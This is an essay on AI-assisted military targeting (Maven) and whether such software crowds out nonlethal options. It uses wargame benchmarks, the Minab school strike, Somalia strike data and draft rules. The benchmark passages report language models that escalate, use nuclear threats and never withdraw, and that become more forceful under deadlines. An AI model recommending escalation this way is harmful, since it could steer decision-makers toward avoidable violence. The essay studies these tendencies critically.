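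The paper looks for problems that suit a better test by having GPT-5.2 propose four approaches to each candidate problem. A smaller model tries to solve the problem with each approach, and GPT-5.2 then judges whether the successful approaches are different from one another. Only problems with more than one working approach can show whether a model lacks variety. Likewise, a staff should not fault software for offering only bombs against a target if nothing else would work. But a mathematical answer is much easier to check than a plan, and none of these four studies tested military plans.

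### Do models lean toward force?

A varied set of options could still leave out restraint, as the first well-known tests suggested. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes wargames from 2024 in which five models each played eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. The models could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. All five were prone to sudden escalation, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation.

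Newer models have shown a related pattern. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The options ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

Time pressure made a large difference. Claude won all its games against the other models without a deadline and 33 percent with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75 percent. Payne reports that one model seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose by a deadline. The deadline a staff puts in a prompt could therefore affect how forceful the answer is.

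The players in these games were rivals trying to win, whereas a planning assistant gives advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to that role by asking eight models to recommend what a government should do. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, which became 9,514 prompts with different countries and wording. Each model answered every prompt five times, for 380,560 responses.

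In the escalation scenarios, the models had five choices: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Picking at random would have given 40 percent, because two of the five choices were nuclear. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 percent of answers, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent. These results suggest that not every model simply prefers force.

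Jensen and colleagues could not judge whether any model was too forceful because they had no correct answers to compare against. A comparison with people would help, and they cite one from 2024 in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

The answers also varied by chance. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, even though only the order of the choices changed. A staff could run a prompt several times to collect more than one recommendation, but a commander who saw only the first answer would not know that a second run might have produced a different one. The answers also depended on the country being advised, with seven of the eight models recommending nuclear options most often for North Korea.

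None of these tests directly examines the choice between bombing and jamming. The escalation menu had no separate entry for jamming, cyber operations, broadcasts or talks, so a model could not show a preference for them. The tests also required one choice at a time. A model that always picks force might still include a good nonlethal plan if asked for three different courses of action, just as a staff officer can prepare a course without favoring it.

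*WARBENCH* (2026) found that all the models it covers did best in conventional wars between states, and suggests this is because their training data includes so much about such wars. In 71 scenarios where one side was much stronger, models often recommended withdrawing too early or launching attacks that could not succeed. Nonlethal means such as work with local leaders are often important in irregular conflicts against weaker opponents, so the models' plans may be less dependable where a commander most needs those alternatives.

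### How much the older results still count

The exact percentages will not carry over to the models that staffs use now. COA-GPT's original test used a model from 2023, the first escalation wargames also used early models, and newer versions have replaced even the models Payne and Jensen tested. Mistakes such as ignoring cloud cover are likely to become rarer as models improve and developers connect better data.

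Limits that people set will not disappear in the same way. A more capable model given COA-GPT's two commands would still produce only attacks, and a model choosing from five levels of escalation still could not recommend jamming. The models' tendency to favor force could also last. The 2024 models did not reduce tensions over a whole game, and the newer ones in Payne's games never withdrew, although the two tests were too different to measure a trend.

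Retraining a model for military use might not remove such a leaning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which examines legal and moral risks in simulated military decisions, argues that the risks could plausibly persist because ingrained biases are hard to remove. But instructions, military data and a wider set of options might change the recommendations considerably. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested xAI's Grok or Nvidia's Nemotron, which are among the models now available in Maven.

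## What do exercises and recent operations show?

US forces using Maven have struck more targets, using fewer personnel, than they could before. It is much harder to tell whether their commanders had more or fewer alternatives, because officials publish the number of targets but reveal little about the means considered for each one.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known exercise evidence comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used to develop Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which many people consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had about 20 people, while the earlier cell had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff.

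These exercises start with basic simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Soldiers look for possible targets, identify and locate them, and filter out those they may not lawfully attack. They then rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire. There is no separate step between ranking and assignment for comparing lethal and nonlethal means.

Probasco does not describe a metric for the comparison with 2003. "Performance" could mean the number of targets a cell handled in a day, the time from finding a target to firing at it, or the share of shots that hit. A cell could match the 2003 cell on one of these measures and fall short on another.

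The two head counts may not cover the same jobs either. The 2003 figure seems to include people who supported the cell from outside. The newer cell also had outside help. At least 21 companies worked on its software, and some sent engineers to work beside the soldiers. If the count includes outside supporters in 2003 but not 20 years later, the ratio of 100 to 1 overstates the reduction in staff.

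Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors involved in the project and watched one development exercise in June 2023. They wanted to learn how the military got the software built, so they did not compare its results with another staff's.

General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by how efficient targeting became. This is a sensible way to keep developers focused on results, but if efficiency means targets per person, a staff that takes time to compare bombing with jamming looks less efficient.

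Army leaders also hope that firing units will one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each one to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people made them all, it would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, or 36 seconds each if two people checked it. Several units might share the work, which would allow more time. The goal doesn't include decisions about which means to use against a target.

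A small cell can still challenge its software. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm worked less well when the weather changed and asked the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms that were losing accuracy. However, although users can see a wrong label on a truck, nothing on the screen shows them that a jammer is missing from the list of options.

### Who might be missing from a cell of 20

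Probasco does not list the jobs in the cell, but suppose it works day and night in two shifts of ten. Eight seats on each shift might go to two intelligence analysts, a weaponeer, a specialist in collateral damage, a lawyer, an artillery officer, an air liaison officer and someone to keep aircraft clear of shellfire. That would leave only two seats on each shift for experts in jamming, cyber operations, space, information and civil affairs.

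The real cell may have assigned its positions differently, and one officer can cover two subjects. But any headquarters that shrinks its cell must choose which expertise to keep. Scarlet Dragon's live exercises ended in firing, and an artillery officer led the development of Maven for that purpose, so the experts on nonlethal means were probably the easiest to leave out.

Software could let those experts contribute remotely. Other services connected their own tools to Maven during an exercise in October 2021, and Space Force operations followed in February 2023. The Air Force's cyber headquarters also supported the project. A cyber specialist hundreds of miles away could therefore suggest a way into the radio relay's control software.

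Someone would still have to ask for the suggestion in time. Before Maven, planners often consulted nonkinetic specialists late because the specialists worked in another room or division. In Iraq, the electronic warfare officers whom Salas credits with shaping plans early sat inside the corps's fires cell.

### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds.

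This interval measures how closely the strikes followed one another, not how long anyone thought about each target, because many crews and planners worked at the same time and staffs had prepared many of the strikes beforehand. The strikes could have landed 86 seconds apart after very different amounts of planning. If 50 planners had worked ten hours a day for five days before the war, their 2,500 hours would have allowed two and a half hours of one person's time per target. If one person had planned all 1,000 strikes in four hours, as Palantir's Shyam Sankar says is now possible, each would have received about 14 seconds.

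*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes better evidence of haste, from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. They said that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and that staff had far less time to finalize targets than in earlier conflicts. They also said that Maven helped staff build and vet proposed target lists in minutes instead of hours.

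If that account is right, planners probably also had less time to compare options, unless they had done so before the order arrived. Staffs can keep plans for fixed sites such as naval bases for years, and those plans may include nonlethal options. The public totals do not show how many of the 1,000 targets had such plans and how many were found during the day.

According to CSIS, Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven cites an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who says computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. If the two gains multiply, a task that once took 50 minutes takes one. A staff could use the time saved to consider alternatives or to work on more targets, but the only public result from Iran is the number of targets.

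### What cyber and space operations did in Iran

US forces used nonlethal means early in the strikes on Iran. At a Pentagon briefing on March 2, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called US Cyber Command and US Space Command the "first movers". Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes him as saying that their operations disrupted communications and sensor networks and left Iran unable to see, coordinate or respond effectively.

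The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* reports Caine's statement that the cyber attacks prepared the way for the air campaign. *Pentagon details cyber, space ‘first mover’ role in Iran operations* quotes him as saying that the two commands also "continuously layered effects" in support of the airstrikes.

This resembles the strike course of action for the river crossing, with a jammer added. The jammer stops the enemy's radios and radars from working so that the aircraft can get through and bomb their targets.

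Some nonlethal operations in Iran may have replaced strikes without any announcement. If a cyber operation had disabled a radar for the whole night, a commander might have taken the radar off the list of sites to bomb. That radar would not be counted among the 1,000 targets struck, and officials would have little reason to reveal how they had disabled it. Caine's remarks neither confirm nor rule out such cases.

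Breaking Defense (2026) notes that he also did not explain what Cyber Command did. Disrupting a sensor network could involve jamming, breaking into computers, or both, and his general phrases do not specify which. Defense Daily's *Hegseth, Caine Offer Details On Iran Strike Campaign* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the campaign had used "classified effects", and that US Central Command mentioned "special capabilities" that it could not yet disclose.

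The briefings suggest that fast targeting need not push nonlethal means out of a campaign altogether. But they give no example of a commander comparing a nonlethal means with a bomb for the same target and choosing the nonlethal one. They also do not show whether Maven was used in planning the cyber and space operations, which specialists may have prepared separately over months.

### The Minab school strike

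On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Erfan cites a Bloomberg count of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

Reporters have established much of what went wrong, though they rely heavily on unnamed officials. Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The Associated Press found, in an assessment published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the school was in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of that base.

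The walls and entrances that separated the school from the base seem to have been complete by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. In 2026, officers at Central Command set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times.

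The software's role is less clear. The headline of Erfan's article attributes the strike to AI, but the text lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag the outdated information, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

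Other officials described warnings that people ignored. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different systems or different kinds of warning.

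Either way, the officers' main mistake was to identify the school as a naval base. Even if they had carefully compared bombs, jammers and cyber operations, they would have been choosing how to act against a naval base, and might still have chosen the bomb. If they had known the building was a school, it would have belonged on the no-strike list, and nobody should have been looking for a way to attack it.

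The strike is still indirectly relevant to the choice of means. Estimating how each option would affect the people nearby requires someone to look closely at who uses the site, and that person might have spotted the playground. The choice of means also determines how much harm a wrong identification does. If 5 of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites, bombing all 1,000 could kill people at each of the five, whereas a temporary loss of communications there would usually do much less harm. A jammer cannot destroy a naval base, but when the intelligence is old, a reversible means has the advantage of leaving room to correct a mistake.

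If the sources are right that officers ignored the alerts reminding them to recheck a target's identity, they could just as easily ignore any other prompt in the software, including one to consider jamming the target.

Minab also shows what can happen when specialists are missing, in this case because of policy. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon dissolved its civilian protection mission as Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. A US official cited in a broadcast carried by WHYY said cuts had reduced the Pentagon's office for preventing civilian casualties by 90 percent and its counterpart at the Middle East command by two-thirds. Erfan reports a larger cut at that command, from ten people to one, and writes that no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

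Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. That legal duty covers both verifying what a target is and choosing how to attack it, and the organization's complaint is about verification.

The military's own findings on the Iran school strike remain secret. Independent investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN. In May the command's chief said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). By September officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

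CNN's sources said Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still planning strikes on Iran could have used it. As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the intelligence and judge how a strike affected the wider mission. One official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, but one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead together.

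### Somalia before and after Maven

The most systematic attempt to measure the effects of early Maven use is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of Somalia that the monitoring group Airwars published with The Intercept in November. Manson reports that Maven's computer vision reached a base in Somalia in December 2017, and the study uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures, and the last row of the table is derived from them.

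| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes account for the other 19.

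The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, but chance could easily produce a rise of that size. The difference is about 6 percentage points, and with so few strikes its standard error is about 5 points.

Shabibi finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven caused the increase. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

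Looser rules are the main rival explanation. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) explains that this removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military used contractors more.

The timing fits that explanation better. Amnesty International dates the surge in strikes to April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. Inquirer News' *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019) reports that Amnesty counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the designation, more than in the previous five years combined. Most of those strikes fall in the study's "before" period, so that period mixes the stricter rules with the looser ones. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar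 strikes that did not, all under the same rules, but only the military has the records for that.

Manson writes that Maven's first models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

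The study provides little evidence about lethal and nonlethal alternatives. The tool deployed to Somalia recognized objects in video and did not rank ways of acting on them. Finding more possible targets could lead to more strikes even if commanders chose among the same means as before.

Shabibi's account of a 2019 raid in Syria bears more directly on the choice of means. During the raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

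A commander with troops nearby might have had other ways to stop a vehicle, such as a warning shot or a blocked road, though there may not have been time for either. The published account describes nothing between the detection and the attack, so readers cannot tell whether the commander considered anything else.

Repeating the Somalia study for recent years would be harder. According to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), US Africa Command has announced at least 104 airstrikes there in 2026, but in 2025 it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

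### The September hearing

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Witnesses focused on whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation really controls the decision.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports testimony to the commission from Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA. Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" and that in many situations the person making the final decision lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the system. Klasing warned that faster targeting can make it hard to establish afterward whether anyone exercised meaningful judgment.

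Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to ask not only how autonomous a system is but also whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. He said that a small change in a statistical system's input can greatly change its output, and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct why a complex system recommended something.

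These arguments apply to the choice of means as well as the choice of target. An officer who sees only a proposal to bomb the relay can approve it, refuse it or ask for something else, and asking takes time. If the officer also sees a workable jamming option, they can compare the two. Without that option, more time would help only if someone used it to look for alternatives.

The witnesses offered expert judgment and examples, such as decisions in Ukraine that now take minutes instead of hours. They had no records of US strikes showing how often officers rejected a recommendation or which alternatives they saw.

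### What the public record lacks

No public account of Scarlet Dragon, the war with Iran or the strikes in Somalia lists the options that a staff considered and rejected for a target. The total of 1,000 targets does not show how many had a nonlethal option, how often a commander chose one, or how many sites came off the list because a cyber operation had already disabled them.

Outsiders also cannot tell why a staff chose a particular option. If a staff bombed a communications site, for example, the reason could be that jamming would have been too brief, that no jammer was available, or that nobody thought of jamming.

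Secrecy explains part of this. If the military published a rejected cyber option, an enemy could learn which network to repair, and commanders have good reason to protect methods they may need again. But the military could release totals by type of means without naming a target, or let cleared investigators compare a sample of strikes.

Such a comparison would depend on the records that staffs and their software kept. Probasco reports that Maven can store battle damage assessments, so some record of results should exist. It is not publicly known whether Maven also stores the options that a user viewed but did not choose.

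## Which rules and designs would keep alternatives in view?

None of the main public rules on military AI requires targeting software to show a nonlethal option or a staff to record why it rejected one. The Pentagon's best-known rule covers weapons and leaves out most software that only makes recommendations. Committees in Congress have drafted wider rules, but these deal much more with how a system picks targets than with how it picks the means to use against them. A commander could order most of the missing safeguards without waiting for the Pentagon or Congress to act.

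### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while semi-autonomous ones engage only what an operator has selected. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore covers a drone that finds and bombs the radio relay by itself, but apparently not software that ranks three aircraft for bombing the relay and leaves the choice to an officer.

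That boundary is becoming harder to draw. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that AI agents that propose courses of action do not fit clearly into the directive's categories. If software passes an approved target straight to an aircraft's fire control computer, a lawyer could argue that the software has become part of the weapon.

The directive regulates some nonlethal means less strictly than bombs. It exempts cyberspace capabilities because other policies already governed them, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but those that use nonlethal, nonkinetic force against equipment do not.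 A jammer that picked out the relay's signal by itself would therefore need fewer approvals than an armed drone that did the same. This may help such jammers reach the force, but it does not put them on a list of options alongside bombs.

Extending the directive to Maven would not fix that either. The directive's interface rules require a system to show which actions are the operator's and which are its own, to report its status, and to let trained operators switch functions on and off. Relevant personnel must also be able to audit its data sources. A screen whose only options were three ways to bomb the relay could meet all these requirements.

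The directive may soon change. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on a presidential memorandum, signed on June 5, that ordered faster adoption of AI. The memorandum also required the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. On September 16, Oliverio still cited the 2023 text as the rule.

### What Congress has drafted

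The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill comes closest to addressing the problem. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that influences decisions on the use of force, including systems for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organization, called this a "big change".

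The list covers both levels of choice: the plan for the river crossing and the means of silencing the relay. But the committee left the content of the guidelines to the Pentagon, which could satisfy the provision with rules on accuracy and training that never mention alternatives.

The Senate committee's version contains more detailed rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, and keep records of "target selection data and logic". The Pentagon would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. But the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

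Records of target selection could show exactly why the software picked the relay without showing why it suggested a bomb. The repository has a similar limit, because if the program left out an available jammer and the bomb hit the intended target, nobody would think to report a failure. Adding "and of the means considered" to the record-keeping clause would cover both cases.

Both committees produced these texts in June 2026, and a committee's draft binds nobody unless Congress passes it.

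### The AI strategy and the civilian harm plan

Oliverio reports that the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its workflows and operational concepts around what AI can do now. A headquarters that rebuilds its targeting process has a good opportunity to include nonlethal means, such as jammers and cyber teams, from the start. But if it builds the process around software that ranks strike aircraft, staff may no longer compare those aircraft with other means.

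The 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan might have helped keep alternatives in view. It was meant to put specialists in civilian harm into commands and make civilian protection part of planning. A staff that has to estimate how bombing the relay would affect the ambulance service has a reason to consider jamming. The plan would give no such reason when the target is far from any civilians.

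*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) still lists a related Pentagon instruction on civilian harm, numbered 3000.17, among the current rules. However, reported staff cuts before the Minab strike removed most of the people who would apply it, and it is unclear how much of the 2022 plan formally remains in force. CBS News also reported a Pentagon directive easing approval rules for airstrikes, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed. Under President Biden, strikes planned in advance had gone through the Joint Staff and the executive branch.

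### How the doctrine changes

The Pentagon approved a replacement for its 2018 targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). Under existing procedures, a person starts each action. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts some steps while a person supervises. According to Wondrasek, it also includes a warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and a part on reducing civilian harm.

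If software starts the matching of means to targets, an officer may no longer have a natural moment to ask for a jammer. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new edition keeps the 2018 instruction to consider all types of engagement.

The next change could come faster. In November 2025 the Joint Chiefs of Staff introduced the 300-day timetable for full revisions and a 100-day process for smaller changes. The April edition came out less than six months later, too soon to be a full revision done on the new timetable, and an official told Bloomberg that the work had taken several years.

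A full revision starts with an assessment of the old text, which can draw on exercises, experiments and lessons from operations. The Joint Staff's doctrine division then circulates a plan for the new edition for 28 days, and the writers have 90 days to produce a draft. The services, the combatant commands and other members comment on it, and a working group settles disputes by consensus or, if necessary, a vote.

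A command that wanted stronger wording on nonlethal means could submit a "critical" comment, meaning that it will not agree to the text as it stands. The comment requires a memo from a general, an admiral or an equivalent civilian. One accepted ground is that the draft omits an "operationally significant topic and leaves a doctrinal void". US Cyber Command could argue that a text on AI-assisted targeting leaves such a void if it lacks guidance on how staffs can keep cyber options on the list. Cyber Command would have one vote, like every other combatant command.

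Joint publications can now include "futures chapters" on emerging practices and possible challenges. A passage on how software should present alternatives might fit there before any headquarters has such software working, because the rest of a publication is supposed to be based on existing capabilities. A joint doctrine note would be another stopgap, but these notes are neither authoritative nor approved doctrine.

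### Maven in the classroom

Training may shape habits sooner than any of these texts. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, describes a planned eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who will operate Maven. Three schools also plan to add Maven to their core curricula: the Command and General Staff College, which educates majors for staff work; the School of Advanced Military Studies, whose students become planners; and the school that prepares officers for command.

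The stated aim is for graduates to be proficient with the systems their units already use. That is sensible, but an officer can be proficient with a ranked list and still not know what it leaves out. An instructor could teach students to look for those omissions in an hour by having them write down their own ways of silencing the relay, then open Maven and see which ones appear.

Instructors have little doctrine to teach from. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* finds that AI's place in the Army's "decide, detect, deliver, assess" targeting method is still underdeveloped. The rules are stricter for weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that Directive 3000.09 calls for training and doctrine that explain the limits of a system's autonomy to its users. The directive doesn't prevent the Army from applying the same standard to Maven.

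### Is a human decision enough?

Many officers think the essential safeguard is already in place. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command wrote, in a post quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, that people will always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot". Task & Purpose reports that retired general Joseph Votel favors using AI in target selection because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, also a retired general, told the same outlet that he distinguishes between AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it.

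Speed can save lives, and anyone who proposes slowing a staff down has to account for that. If the truck in the forest carried rockets instead of a radio, and they were aimed at the crossing site, an officer who spent ten minutes comparing jammers might lose a company of soldiers. A quick strike could also protect civilians by destroying the launcher before it drove into the town. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports congressional oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hard part will be loosening restrictions promptly as the technology improves.

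Critics doubt that a final approval carries as much weight as it used to. Clark observes that many planners with different expertise used to check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to follow how software reaches a recommendation. The scholar Craig Douglas Albert, as summarized by Wondrasek, adds that oversight means little when people approve mechanically under time pressure.

The scored relay example shows that a careful officer with full authority and plenty of time can still approve a worse option than the best one available. With civilian loss and later reuse counted, doing nothing scored 10 points, bombing 4.5 and jamming 3, where lower is better. An officer who sees only the bomb compares 4.5 with 10 and rightly approves it, but gets a worse result than one who also sees the jammer.

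A human decision is therefore a much better safeguard against a bad strike than against a missing alternative. All three decisions that Cooper reserves for people are about shooting. The argument from speed still holds for the rocket launcher, because seconds matter and jamming a radio would not stop the rockets. It is weaker for the relay on the hill, which a staff may have known about for weeks. Any new safeguard should distinguish between these two kinds of target.

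### A nonlethal entry for every nomination

A rule requiring each target nomination to include the best available nonlethal means could keep alternatives in view. This is an inference from how options get lost, and no official or researcher named here has proposed it in this form. US Northern Command comes closest by sending new targets to a nonkinetic working group.

For the relay, the entry might read, "Jam the receiver; aircraft needed for two days; request five days ahead." Each entry would need only the means, the vulnerability, the preparation time and any permission required. The rule would fit naturally in the Joint Chiefs' 230-page instruction on target development, which Aftergood's *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (2016) described after the instruction was disclosed. Software could then enforce the rule. Maven already operates in every combatant command,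 according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), so one new field in a form could reach all of them.

Staffs would probably fill in some of these fields with nonsense, such as "drop leaflets" as the alternative for a radar target. Many officers have spent decades writing throwaway courses of action and could easily do the same here. Accepting "none" as an answer would remove much of the temptation, because a staff that had looked and found no alternative could say so. Specialists could also check a random sample. A 5 percent sample of 1,000 entries is 50, which one person could review in a day.

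The time needed to write the entries is a more serious problem. At ten minutes each, 1,000 entries would take 167 hours. If the targets fell into 25 types, such as hilltop relays or mobile radars, specialists could write one general entry per type, at an hour each, and finish in 25 hours. Planners would then have to check whether the general entry fits each target, since small differences can change an estimate. General entries would also help with targets that appear without warning, when nobody has time to write a new entry.

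### A reason for each rejection

The closest published proposal comes from Eli Talbert, one of several people whose ideas Wondrasek collects. Talbert would require a one-sentence rationale, among other measures, to slow the irreversible parts of the kill chain. Extending this to require a reason for rejecting each alternative, as well as for choosing one, is an inference.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff already do something similar when they revise doctrine. An official goes through every comment on a draft, proposes to accept, modify or reject it, and should give a reason for each rejection. An officer who proposes jamming a relay in targeting cannot expect a reason if the proposal is rejected.

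Short standard reasons would be quicker to enter than sentences and easier to count:

| Reason | What it might mean for the relay | Who could do something about it |
|---|---|---|
| Not available | The jamming aircraft belongs to another command | Planners, by asking for one earlier |
| No authority | Nobody on the staff may contact the company | The commander, by seeking permission |
| Too slow | Access to the control software would take weeks | Cyber planners, by starting sooner on similar targets |
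| Not effective | The brigade also has a field telephone line | Nobody; the rejection is sound |
| No estimate | Nobody can predict how the receiver will respond to jamming | The developers of the prediction tools |
| See restricted file | The ordinary record gives no details | Officers with the right clearance |

If half the rejections in a month gave "no authority" as the reason, the commander would know that better software was not the answer.

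Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. A note that a cyber option exists but that commanders are saving it for later would be valuable to a spy. Staffs could reduce the risk by writing "see restricted file" for every sensitive network, whether or not an option exists, so that the ordinary record doesn't reveal which networks have one. Some commanders may also fear that investigators will use the record against them after a strike goes wrong. The record could hurt a commander who ignored a good alternative, but it would protect one who had a sound reason and would otherwise have only memory to rely on.

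Recording reasons also takes time. Palantir's Shyam Sankar says planning for 1,000 targets now takes four hours. If a planner needed 30 seconds per target to enter reasons for rejecting three means, that would add more than eight hours. Planning would take about three times as long, though by his account still far less time than before the software.

### A display that separates plans from strikes

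No source quoted here proposes a screen that separates courses of action from engagement options, so this design is also an inference. The top of the screen would show the approved course of action and the effect it requires, for instance "blinding course: brigade loses its radio link for two days". The engagement options would appear below it, labeled as such. The software would show the best option of each kind before any variations on the leading one, so that multiple ways to bomb the relay could not push jamming off the screen.

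| Way of affecting the relay | Best option | Chance of success | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy it | Jet with a bomb | 89 to 91% | 500 strikes |
| Jam it | Jamming aircraft | 62 to 98% | 5 missions |
| Break into its software | Cyber operation | Perhaps even | One specialist's opinion |
| Persuade its owner | Request to the company | Less likely than not | One adviser's opinion |

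The figures are the invented ones from the scored example, with a margin of one standard error on either side. Showing a plain "80%" for the jammer beside "90%" for the bomb would suggest that both estimates are equally reliable, and could mislead an officer into choosing a jammer that nobody has properly tested. Ranges and a note on the evidence show how much the reliability differs. Where the only basis is an opinion, words misrepresent the evidence less than numbers do. The drawback is that cautious officers may choose the bomb more often because its range is so narrow, though sometimes that will be the right choice.

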